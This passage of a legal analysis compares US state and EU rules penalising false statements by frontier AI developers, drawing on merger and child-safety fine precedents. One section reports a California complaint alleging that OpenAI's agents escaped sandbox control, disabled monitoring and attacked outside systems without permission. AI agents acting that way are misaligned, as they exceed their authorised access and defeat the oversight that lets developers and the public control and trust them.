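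A Chinese company that sells subscriptions to Californians and publishes an English-language safety report for its customers has an obvious connection to California. If the company has no customers there and misleads a newspaper in Beijing, the connection is very weak. A French company that lets anyone download its model for free is somewhere in between. Under SB 53, making a model available to others counts as deploying it, whether or not they pay, but the company may have done nothing aimed at California.

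California also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. Under *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), a US Supreme Court decision, a state's courts can hear any kind of claim against a company only if the company is "at home" in that state, which usually means it is incorporated or headquartered there. OpenAI and Anthropic are at home in California. A claim against a foreign developer must instead arise from, or relate to, the developer's own dealings with the state.

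Online sales make jurisdiction easier to show than it used to be. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify in California for collecting data from his phone, even though Shopify treated Californians like everyone else. A developer that misled its paying subscribers in California would struggle to show that its case was different. The argument for jurisdiction is weaker against a developer that only posted a model for download.

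The attorney general must then serve the developer with the lawsuit. A foreign company that registers to do business in California must name a local agent to receive the papers. If there is no agent, the attorney general may be able to serve an American subsidiary, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Volkswagenwerk AG v. Schlunk* (1988), provided state law treats the subsidiary as the parent's agent. Otherwise the papers usually have to go abroad under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court documents between countries.

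China does not accept service by post under the treaty, so the attorney general would have to send the papers through China's Ministry of Justice. The ministry might object that the treaty covers only "civil or commercial" matters and that a state's claim for a penalty is not one, or that serving the papers would harm China's sovereignty or security. If the ministry did not respond for six months, the California court could enter a default judgment against the developer. The attorney general would then have to collect the judgment, which is much harder if the developer's assets are in China.

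The US Constitution also limits state laws that affect other places. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A law that treats local and outside companies alike is not invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. SB 53 treats both alike, so a general challenge on this ground looks weak.

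A foreign developer might have a stronger argument under *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, and the Supreme Court struck the law down because it interfered with the president's diplomacy. If the United States and China agreed on how developers should report AI risks, a Chinese developer could argue that SB 53 interfered with the agreement. Without such an agreement, its case would be much weaker.

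Developers can raise a free speech defence wherever they are based. xAI challenged another California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block that law while the case continued, and xAI appealed (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). A ban on false statements is generally easier to defend than a duty to publish, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But an executive's remarks in a political debate about AI risk might not be commercial speech, and a court would be more cautious about penalising them.

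### New York and Illinois

By contrast, the first version of New York's RAISE Act banned only "knowingly" false or materially misleading statements and omissions, and only in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. The state would have had to prove what the developer knew, and the ban would not have covered statements made in interviews.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's language. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk or its management, without the word "knowingly". The amendment therefore made violations easier to prove. But it also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.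 The cap for a first violation is $1 million instead of $10 million, and the cap for each later one is $3 million instead of $30 million. California's maximum stays at $1 million even for repeat violations.

New York has also dealt more directly with developers based elsewhere. Its law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a court has less to infer about its reach. Before a large developer does any of these things, it must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services that gives its identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). The filing tells the state whom to pursue, but a foreign developer that refuses to file would still be difficult to serve.

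The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also contains a section on rulemaking authority. Depending on how far that authority extends, New York might be able to clarify parts of the law without passing new legislation.

The Illinois law closely mirrors the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so Illinois courts will probably not require proof that a developer knew its statement was false. Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). These audits could make false statements easier to detect than in California, because an auditor can compare what a developer said with what it did. The framework and audit requirements take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

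| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Must the state prove that the developer knew the statement was false? | No | No, since the 2026 amendment | Probably not |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
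| Independent audits | None required | None required | From 1 January 2028 |

A false statement on a developer's website reaches all three states. From January 2027, a large developer could therefore owe up to $3 million for a first offence if each state sued and won. For a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion, that is 0.15% of revenue.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on AI. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of SB 53's reporting requirements, if the federal standard is at least as strict or substantially equivalent. That option covers only incident reports, so it does not affect the ban on false statements.

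The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*). In November 2025, a coalition of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose a preemption clause that Congress was considering in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Congress passed the bill in December without the clause. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

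Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by October companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from the president. Because that framework is voluntary, it does not displace state law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework. Congress could still replace it, and a developer that expects this has some reason to delay a case.

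### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case followed the July hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI and others later found more incidents in which OpenAI's agents had entered or attacked computer systems, including some of the company's own, without permission.

Much of the case concerns OpenAI's statements about its safety measures. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in secure sandboxes and with robust monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the hack that its agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face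 told it about the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. His office served an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). OpenAI allegedly answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 does not impose a fine for ignoring a request for information. When a company resists a subpoena, an attorney general would normally ask a court to order compliance.

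OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has decided the case yet.

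The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, but neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, since a breach of it could count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53's own remedy for a false statement is a civil penalty.

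SB 53's bans could also apply to any of OpenAI's alleged assurances made after the law took effect in January 2026. A claim about secure sandboxes is arguably a claim about managing catastrophic risk, and a claim to have followed a policy falls under the framework ban if the policy was in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI could invoke the exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It would have trouble showing good faith if its staff had seen the warning signs and ignored them. If they had missed the signs, the dispute would be over whether a reasonable company would have noticed them.

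According to state officials, the hack itself did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical terms, so those states might not have received a report either. If OpenAI had said nothing to the states, they could not have penalised its silence under the ban on false statements.

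### Whether the ban rewards silence

A ban on false statements may discourage candour, because a developer can comply by saying nothing. Arnold and Llerena argue that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Bonta's suit partly supports their argument. Boone reports that the complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that its agents could disable monitoring and a later research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

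Lawyers already advise companies to choose less precise words. Pao and colleagues recommend checking public statements for terms such as "all", "every" and "fully", and using plain, nontechnical language that a court is less likely to measure against a definition. They cite an investors' lawsuit over Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. The court allowed claims about "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but not about "fully driverless". An AI developer could follow this advice by replacing "the model refused 98% of the prompts in our bioweapons test" with "we take biosecurity seriously", which nobody could prove false but which would give readers no information.

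SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Omitting the report carries the same maximum penalty as lying in it, so a large developer gains nothing under SB 53 by staying silent. But the Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures, and a developer can comply with a fairly thin summary. A smaller frontier developer must publish only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and can leave out catastrophic risk.

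The good-faith exception also helps, because a developer that honestly reports test results should not owe a penalty if they later prove wrong. A cautious lawyer may still prefer silence, because a court would decide only afterwards whether the statement was reasonable. But SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, so it is unlikely to be the lawyer's main worry. A statement that misleads investors or consumers could already lead to a much more expensive lawsuit under older laws.

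Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only the risk assessments it carries out, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to test less rigorously or not at all. The ban on false statements offers limited protection against this. A developer that claimed its model was safe without testing it would struggle to defend the claim as reasonable, but one that tested little and claimed little would not violate the ban.

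Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report more incidents, including losses of control that harm nobody, and would keep confidential information private. Companies that disclosed such incidents would then stand out less, because their competitors would have to disclose theirs. OpenAI had opposed the stricter bill that preceded SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

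## How regulators have proved and priced false answers

The Commission has not yet fined a developer under Article 101, but it has punished false answers under other laws. Since 2017 it has fined Facebook, General Electric and the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich for misleading it during merger reviews. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has fined TikTok and the owner of OnlyFans for inaccurate answers about child safety. In each case, the regulator learned of the falsehood from a customer, a complainant or the company itself, not through its own checks.

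### General Electric's unmentioned turbine

In January 2017 General Electric (GE) asked the Commission to approve its purchase of LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades. LM also supplied GE's rivals, and the Commission wanted to know whether GE might cut them off. That depended partly on which turbines GE would soon be selling, and GE had to provide information on the notification form about products likely to reach the market in the next few years. GE replied that it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its 6-megawatt model.

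In fact, GE had been offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine since December, according to the European Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019). Nine days after GE filed the form, a customer wrote to the Commission unprompted to say that GE had shared its technology and its plans to enter the market. The Commission then demanded GE's documents on any turbine above 6 megawatts, whatever its stage of development, and received more than 350.

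In an earlier request in November 2016, the Commission had asked GE for documents explaining its strategy for developing a larger turbine. GE sent only four, none dated later than September 2016, when, according to GE, it had rejected the project. The documents from the later request included monthly project schedules, which showed that work had continued on the same timetable after the supposed rejection.

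GE said its errors were minor and inadvertent, and that the Commission should have asked more questions if it had doubts. The Commission replied that it had asked repeatedly. GE had also described its competitors' future turbines at length in the same form, so it plainly understood the question. It did not help GE that it had relied on its lawyers, or that the Commission would have approved the merger anyway. The Commission found GE negligent and fined it €52 million.

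The Commission fined GE only for the statement in its formal notification. GE had played down the turbine in a phone call, emails and draft forms, but the Commission treated those as context. If it takes the same approach under the AI Act, a false remark in an informal dialogue with the AI Office will matter mainly as evidence against a developer that repeats it in a formal reply.

### Facebook and Sigma-Aldrich

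When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission, in its notification and again in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably and automatically match people's accounts on the two services. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed such matching. The Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) explains that the matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this.

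Facebook said publicly that its errors were unintentional. It admitted the infringement and waived its rights to see the Commission's file and to have a hearing, so the Commission lowered its fine. Facebook did not plan to appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission fines Facebook €110m for providing misleading information* (2017).

The Commission can revoke a merger approval based on incorrect information from one of the companies. It let Facebook keep WhatsApp because in 2014 it had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match accounts, and had found no competition problem even in that case. The fine was less than 1% of the $19 billion price Facebook had announced for WhatsApp.

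The Sigma-Aldrich case concerned an omission. In 2015 the Commission approved Merck's takeover of the company on condition that part of Sigma-Aldrich's laboratory chemicals business be sold, and Honeywell bought it. Sigma-Aldrich did not disclose iCap, an innovation project closely linked to that business, even when answering specific requests for information (Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *EC fines Sigma-Aldrich for non-disclosure*). If it had, it would probably have had to sell the project too.

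The Commission learned of iCap from a third party's complaint during the sale (Slaughter and May, 2021). It fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for three infringements. Merck, by then the owner, disagreed with the fine and said it would review the decision (MLex's *Merck KGaA disagrees with EU's Sigma-Aldrich fine, will review decision*). The Commission also investigated Merck but did not penalise it.

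### Careless answers about child safety

Ofcom's two cases involved mistakes that the companies reported themselves. In 2023 Ofcom asked TikTok how many users had switched on Family Pairing, its parental controls. TikTok's figures were too low because of a fault in its tracking system. Ofcom's *Final Decision On the breach and penalty in respect of TikTok's compliance* (2024) reports that a TikTok team noticed anomalies in the data on 10 November. On 13 November TikTok asked Ofcom not to publish the figures, on grounds of confidentiality, but raised no doubt about their accuracy. It did not tell Ofcom about the problem until 1 December, two weeks before Ofcom published its child safety report, and Ofcom had to remove the figures.

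TikTok said it had never intended to give inaccurate data, and it had little reason to, since the error made its parental controls look less popular than they were. Ofcom found no sign of deliberate or reckless conduct, but it criticised TikTok for not checking the figures against a second data source, which TikTok later discovered it had. Ofcom also treated TikTok's delay in reporting the error as a separate breach of its duty to cooperate. The AI Act, by contrast, does not expressly require a developer to correct an inaccurate reply.

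OnlyFans, a platform known for pornography, used software that estimated a new user's age from a live photo. Anyone who seemed younger than a chosen "challenge age" had to prove their age in another way, which gave some protection if the software overestimated a child's age. In 2022 and again in 2023, OnlyFans's owner, Fenix, told Ofcom that the challenge age was 23, but a programmer had accidentally set it to 20.

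Fenix discovered the mistake in January 2024, when the software's supplier showed the real setting in a presentation. Fenix told Ofcom 18 days after confirming the error. By then, Ofcom had published the wrong number in an official report. The executive responsible for the original answer had relied on what the team said, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Fenix International Limited (Fenix)'s compliance with its duty* (2025).

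Ofcom had also investigated whether OnlyFans' age checks protected children properly. *Investigating OnlyFans' compliance with its duties to protect under-18s from restricted material* (2024) records that Ofcom closed that part of the case without making any findings. It still fined Fenix £1.05 million for the inaccurate answers, which it could prove by comparing the age threshold Fenix had reported, 23, with the one it had actually used, 20. An AI regulator that cannot establish whether a developer's safeguards were adequate might still be able to prove that the developer misdescribed them.

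### TikTok's servers in China

TikTok also gave a false account to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises its compliance with EU privacy law. During an inquiry that began in 2021, TikTok said staff in China could view European users' data remotely, but that it did not store the data on servers there. In April 2025 it told the regulator that in February it had found some European users' data on servers in China. TikTok said it had discovered the problem through its own monitoring and had deleted the data.

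The following month, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million for the remote access and for failing to explain it properly to users, but not for the false account. In July 2025 the regulator opened a second inquiry, into the storage of data in China.

EU privacy law has no specific penalty for false answers. The nearest equivalent is the penalty for failing to cooperate with a regulator, which can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, does have a penalty for false information, capped at 1% of turnover. But the Commission's first fine under that law, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data.

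### What the regulators had to prove

The Commission did not need to prove that anyone meant to deceive it. Even though Facebook's staff knew that they could match accounts, the Commission found only that the company had been "at least negligent". 1848's *Commission fines Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for providing misleading information* reports that the Commission used similar wording for Sigma-Aldrich, "deliberately or at least negligently". Article 101 covers both intention and negligence, so the Commission could leave intent undecided in an AI case too.

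The European Commission also did not have to show that the false answers changed its decisions. It would have approved both the GE and Facebook mergers with the correct information. A developer that hid a bad test result therefore could not expect to escape a fine by proving that its model was safe enough to sell.

Showing that the answer was false may be harder. GE admitted that its form was inaccurate "in limited respects" but denied misleading the Commission about the project's rejection, arguing that its explanations had not implied that the project was completely disrupted. Statements about AI models leave more room for disputes about meaning. Whether a model "can" help build a weapon depends on how testers prompt it, how many attempts they make and what they count as help.

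A regulator can avoid much of this by asking for records instead of conclusions. The Commission made progress with GE once it requested documents on any larger turbine "irrespective of the stage of development". A regulator might similarly ask an AI developer for every test of a model's biological capabilities, with the date, settings and raw results. If the developer left one out, the two sides would dispute whether a document existed rather than what "can" means.

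The regulators differ on how long the breach lasts when a company gives a false answer. Ofcom treated Fenix's breach as continuing for more than 16 months, until the company corrected its answer. The Commission treats the infringement as instantaneous, and it dated GE's to the day GE filed the form. If it applies that view to the AI Act, the five-year time limit for a fine will start when the developer sends its false reply, even if the developer never corrects it.

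### Fines far below the maximum

The table compares each fine with the legal maximum. In EU merger cases, the maximum is 1% of worldwide turnover. Under the British rules for video platforms, it is 5% of "qualifying revenue" or £250,000, whichever is higher.

| Case | Time until the regulator learned the truth | Fine | Legal maximum | Fine as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | 2 years | €110 million | About €250 million | 44% |
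| General Electric, 2019 | 9 days | €52 million | €1.03 billion | 5% |
| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | About a year | €7.5 million | About €21 million or €175 million | 36% or 4% |
| TikTok (Ofcom), 2024 | 3 months | £1.875 million | £22 million | 8% |
| Fenix (OnlyFans), 2025 | 16 months | £1.05 million | At most about £50 million | At least 2% |
| TikTok (Ireland), 2025 | Up to 3½ years | None for the false account | Not applicable | Not applicable |

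Some of these maximums are estimates. Facebook's is based on its 2016 revenue of $27.6 billion. Sigma-Aldrich's depends on whether the 1% applies to its own sales before the takeover or to those of the whole Merck group in 2020. Ofcom kept Fenix's qualifying revenue confidential, so the table uses Fenix's global revenue of $1.3 billion. Facebook and Sigma-Aldrich also each committed more than one infringement. If the cap applies to each infringement separately, their fines were even further below the maximum.

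Facebook's fine was more than twice GE's, although GE's turnover was about four times as large. Facebook had given the false answer twice, and its staff had known the truth. GE also persuaded the Commission to consider the value of the deal and how small its wind business was relative to the whole group. Google could make the same argument about a false answer on one of its models, because most of its revenue comes from advertising, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not, because AI models are their main business.

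Cooperation reduced some companies' fines but not others'. Facebook's admission reduced its fine. GE also admitted inaccuracies but turned down a formal cooperation procedure that offered a reduction, and the Commission then found no mitigating circumstances. Ofcom took 25% off TikTok's penalty and 30% off Fenix's because they settled. It gave "significant weight" to TikTok's decision to report itself but counted Fenix's 18-day delay as an aggravating factor.

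Ofcom also relied on TikTok for the revenue figure that determines the maximum fine. TikTok reported about £445 million for the UK alone. Ofcom thought the law probably meant revenue from the whole European Economic Area, but it did not ask for that figure because the fine was far below the maximum either way. The AI Act uses worldwide turnover, which makes this problem less likely, at least for developers that publish audited accounts.

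The fines are still much larger than they used to be. Before 2004, the Commission could impose at most €50,000 for misleading information in a merger case, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017). These few fines from other areas of law cannot predict the first fine under Article 101, but they give little reason to expect one close to the 3% maximum.

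### Whether the truth would come out about an AI model

These cases show which kinds of false answer tend to be discovered, but not how often companies get away with lying, because nobody can count the lies that were never discovered.

Facebook's false answer became known because the company eventually wanted to use the ability it had denied having. The same could happen to a developer that tells the AI Office its model cannot carry out long programming tasks alone and then advertises that it can. Commercial pressure is much less likely to expose a false answer about weapons, because no developer will advertise that its model gives good advice on nerve agents. Users may discover such an ability, but only after the model's release.

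GE was exposed because it had to show customers the turbine before it was finished, so people outside the company knew about it. AI developers also share information with outsiders, including cloud providers, early customers and the firms they hire to test their models. A testing firm that saw what a developer told the regulator would know if the developer had changed the firm's results. But the developer's reply is normally confidential, and the firm may have signed a confidentiality agreement of its own. Article 91 requests go to model providers, so the Commission might have to rely on the testing firm to volunteer what it knows.

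The Commission acknowledged in the GE decision that companies are often its only source on unreleased products, and that it would probably not have discovered the truth without the customer's letter. The customer knew whom to tell because it had already been in contact with the Commission about a rival merger. The AI Office's whistleblower tool and its channel for companies that build on other developers' models may give more people a way to report false answers.

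The Commission found its best evidence against GE in internal documents, but only after learning from the letter what to look for. AI developers produce plenty of similar evidence, since automated tests usually leave dated logs and employees discuss the results in writing. Documents are less useful when a developer has avoided finding out what its model can do. If it ran only a short, easy test and accurately reported that the model failed, nothing in its files would contradict the report.

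Self-reporting works well for honest mistakes, which are likely to be common in AI testing. A developer could easily believe that a safety filter was on when an engineer had switched it off, much as Fenix believed that its challenge age was 23. But TikTok and Fenix admitted to carelessness, for which they could expect a modest fine. A developer that had lied would have far more to lose by confessing, and neither case suggests that it would confess.

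The AI Office can test the product itself, which merger officials could not do with GE's unfinished turbine. Outside researchers exposed Volkswagen's false emissions figures by driving its cars on ordinary roads. If a developer claimed that its model could not do something, evaluators with access under Article 92 could disprove the claim by getting the model to do it. They would still need documents or witnesses to show that the developer knew, or should have known, about the ability when it replied. Failing to find the ability would not prove the developer right, because a more skilled tester might succeed.

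## The authorised representative of a non-EU developer

The companies that the Commission and Ofcom fined for false answers all had offices or subsidiaries in the regulator's jurisdiction. An AI developer can sell access to a model across the EU without either. The AI Act therefore requires many non-EU developers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which gives the authorities an address, a copy of the technical file and someone who has to answer their questions. But the Act does not let the Commission fine the representative of a general-purpose model's developer, so if that developer sends a false answer through its representative, the Commission still has to collect the fine from the developer.

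### Who must appoint a representative, and for what

A provider established outside the EU must appoint a representative by written mandate before it puts a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (Articles 22 and 54 respectively). The definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text allows any person or company located or established in the EU to accept the mandate, so a lawyer working alone would qualify. The Act requires notified bodies to take out liability insurance, but it does not require a representative to have insurance, capital or technical expertise.

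The table compares the representative's duties for high-risk systems, taken from the European Commission's *Article 22*, with those for models, taken from Osborne Clarke's text. The declaration of conformity in the table is the provider's signed statement that a system meets the Act's requirements.

| | High-risk AI system (Article 22) | General-purpose AI model (Article 54) |
|---|---|---|
| What the representative must verify | The provider has drawn up the technical documentation and declaration of conformity, and has carried out the right assessment procedure | The provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled all its duties under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55 |
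| What it must keep available for 10 years | The documentation, the declaration, any certificate and the provider's contact details | The documentation, along with the provider's contact details |
| What it must supply on a reasoned request | Everything needed to show conformity, including logs that the provider controls | Everything the AI Office needs to check compliance |
| Whom it must tell if it ends the mandate because of a breach | The market surveillance authority and, where relevant, the notified body | The AI Office |
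| Exemption for open-source products | None | Yes, unless the model presents systemic risk |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | 2 August 2025 |

According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first requests for information show that it expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. The Commission can fine a provider that has not appointed one, because Article 101 covers any breach of the Act's relevant provisions. It can also ask the provider to comply with Article 54, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

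The mandate must allow the authorities to contact the representative "in addition to or instead of" the provider. This partly solves the problem of serving documents abroad. If a developer in Singapore has a representative in Vienna, the Commission can send its questions to Vienna, and the developer will find it hard to claim it never received them. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* cites a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble that describes the representative as the provider's contact person in the EU.

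It is less certain that the Commission could deliver a fine in the same way. The mandate covers "all issues related to ensuring compliance" with the Act. The developer might argue that a fine punishes a past breach rather than ensuring compliance, though the Commission could reply that it uses fines to ensure compliance. The representative may also lack the authority to conduct the developer's defence. Under the Commission's procedural rules, anyone who submits observations on preliminary findings must attach written proof of authority to act for the provider, and a mandate limited to the tasks in Article 54 might not be enough.

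### The exemption for open models

A provider does not need a representative for a model that it releases under a free and open-source licence if it also publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This exemption does not apply to models that present systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore falls into this category, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as presenting systemic risk.

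The exemption can cover a model trained on the scale of V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A new model trained on that scale and released under a suitable licence would need no representative, even if millions of Europeans used it, unless the Commission designated it. The most capable open models of 2026 may well be above the threshold.

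The licence also has to be open. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it restricts who may use the model or for what purpose. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so on the Commission's reading Llama would not be exempt.

A developer exempt from appointing a representative must still answer a request for information, and the Commission can fine it for a false answer. But the Commission has to find and serve the developer without a representative's help. The exemption therefore matters most for open-model developers with no office in the EU, which are already the hardest to reach.

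The exemption for open models also gives a developer a reason to lie about how much computation it used. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Suppose a developer of an open model used 2 × 10^25 operations but tells the Commission that it used 9 × 10^24. If the Commission believes this, the developer avoids the duties for models with systemic risk and doesn't have to appoint a representative, who would have to check whether it had fulfilled those duties.

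### What a representative might notice

On paper, the representative of a model's developer must verify that the developer has fulfilled all its obligations under Articles 53 and 55, which include testing the most advanced models and reducing their risks. Friedl (2025) notes that this can require access to a wide range of internal documents, and the Act obliges the developer to enable the representative to do its work.

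A representative can more easily check that a document exists than that it is accurate. In the earlier example, the developer's model gave useful help on 36 of 400 questions about biological weapons. If the developer's test report lists only 6, the representative will see a complete report with a plausible number. To find the error, it would need the raw results and someone able to interpret them. The Act does not specify how thoroughly the representative must check.

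A representative must end the mandate if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. "Has reason to consider" means that a representative cannot protect itself by ignoring an obvious problem. If its file gives a figure of 36 and the developer asks it to send a reply giving 6, it should resign and report the discrepancy. Such a report could be valuable to a regulator that relies on tips from outsiders, as the Commission did with General Electric.

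The developer chooses and pays the representative. A firm known for resigning might struggle to find clients, and a developer that planned to lie could look for a firm that asks few questions. Even if the representative suspects nothing, its copy of the file may still help the Commission, which can compare it with any different version the developer later produces.

Resignation also disadvantages the regulator, which loses its local contact just when it has learned of a possible breach. The developer must appoint a replacement to keep selling, but Article 54 sets no deadline for this and does not cover what happens to the departing representative's file. EU law on medical devices, by contrast, requires an agreement on handing over documents when a manufacturer changes its representative.

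Friedl points out that the importer of a high-risk system must also check that the provider has appointed a representative. But the Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems, so nobody in the supply chain has the same responsibility for a general-purpose model.

### Whether the representative can be fined

Article 99(4)(b) lets authorities fine authorised representatives only in relation to high-risk systems, though Friedl applies it to general-purpose models as well. The provision penalises breaches of "obligations of authorised representatives pursuant to Article 22" and does not mention Article 54, which covers representatives for general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine under Article 101 covers only "providers of general-purpose AI models".

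A representative does not count as a provider merely because it acts for one. If it forwards the developer's false figure of 6 to the AI Office, the Commission can fine the developer under Article 101, but not the representative, even if the representative knew that the figure was false and should have resigned. The AI Act provides no fine for the representative in this case, though national criminal law might apply to someone who knowingly passed on a forged document.

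National governments probably cannot fill this gap. The original text of Article 99(1), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, required them to set penalties for "infringements" by operators. The Digital Omnibus changed this to "any infringement" and added an explicit mention of administrative fines. The Act's definition of an operator includes authorised representatives, so a country could argue that it may fine a representative for breaching Article 54. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter that contains Article 54.

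The representative of a model's developer may face a fine in one situation, when it gives a false reply to a national authority. Article 54 requires the representative to cooperate with national authorities too, so one of them might question it about a model built into a high-risk system. Article 99(5) penalises false replies to these authorities without specifying who must have supplied the information, so a false reply from the representative could bring a fine. The representative would not risk a fine by giving the same reply to the Commission.

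If the developer gave its representative the right figure and the representative sent the wrong one, the developer, not the representative, would face a fine. It might argue that it was neither dishonest nor negligent. Article 91 makes a client fully responsible for false information supplied by its lawyers, but has no such rule for representatives. The Commission would probably still win in most cases, because a representative by definition acts on the provider's behalf, and a developer that let an important reply go out unread would have trouble showing that it had taken care.

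From December 2027, representatives for high-risk systems will face fines of their own, though these may be very small. Under the lower cap for small and medium-sized companies, an independent firm with a turnover of €2 million would owe at most €60,000 for breaching its duties under Article 22, or €20,000 for giving a false answer. The maximum would rise to only €1.5 million for a firm with a turnover of €50 million, the most a medium-sized company may have under the EU's usual definition.

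The fines could be much larger if a developer appointed its own subsidiary. EU competition law usually treats a parent company and a subsidiary it controls as a single undertaking. If the courts did so here, the subsidiary of a group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaching its duties as a representative, or €20 million for a false answer. A developer would therefore have a reason to hire an outside firm instead.

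Other EU laws provide more clearly for representatives' liability. The Digital Services Act expressly allows authorities to hold a platform's legal representative liable for breaches of that law. The medical devices rules make a representative jointly liable for defective devices when a manufacturer outside the EU has failed in its duties. The AI Act contains neither provision, which makes it harder to argue that Article 54 was meant to create such liability implicitly.

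New EU product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, let an injured person claim compensation from the authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the EU. A model developer's representative may fall within these rules, in which case a user harmed by a defective model could recover money from the representative even though the Commission could not.

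### What happened in data protection

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required many foreign companies to appoint a representative since 2018. Under one of its recitals, the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company breaks the law. Regulators and courts have had to decide what that means.

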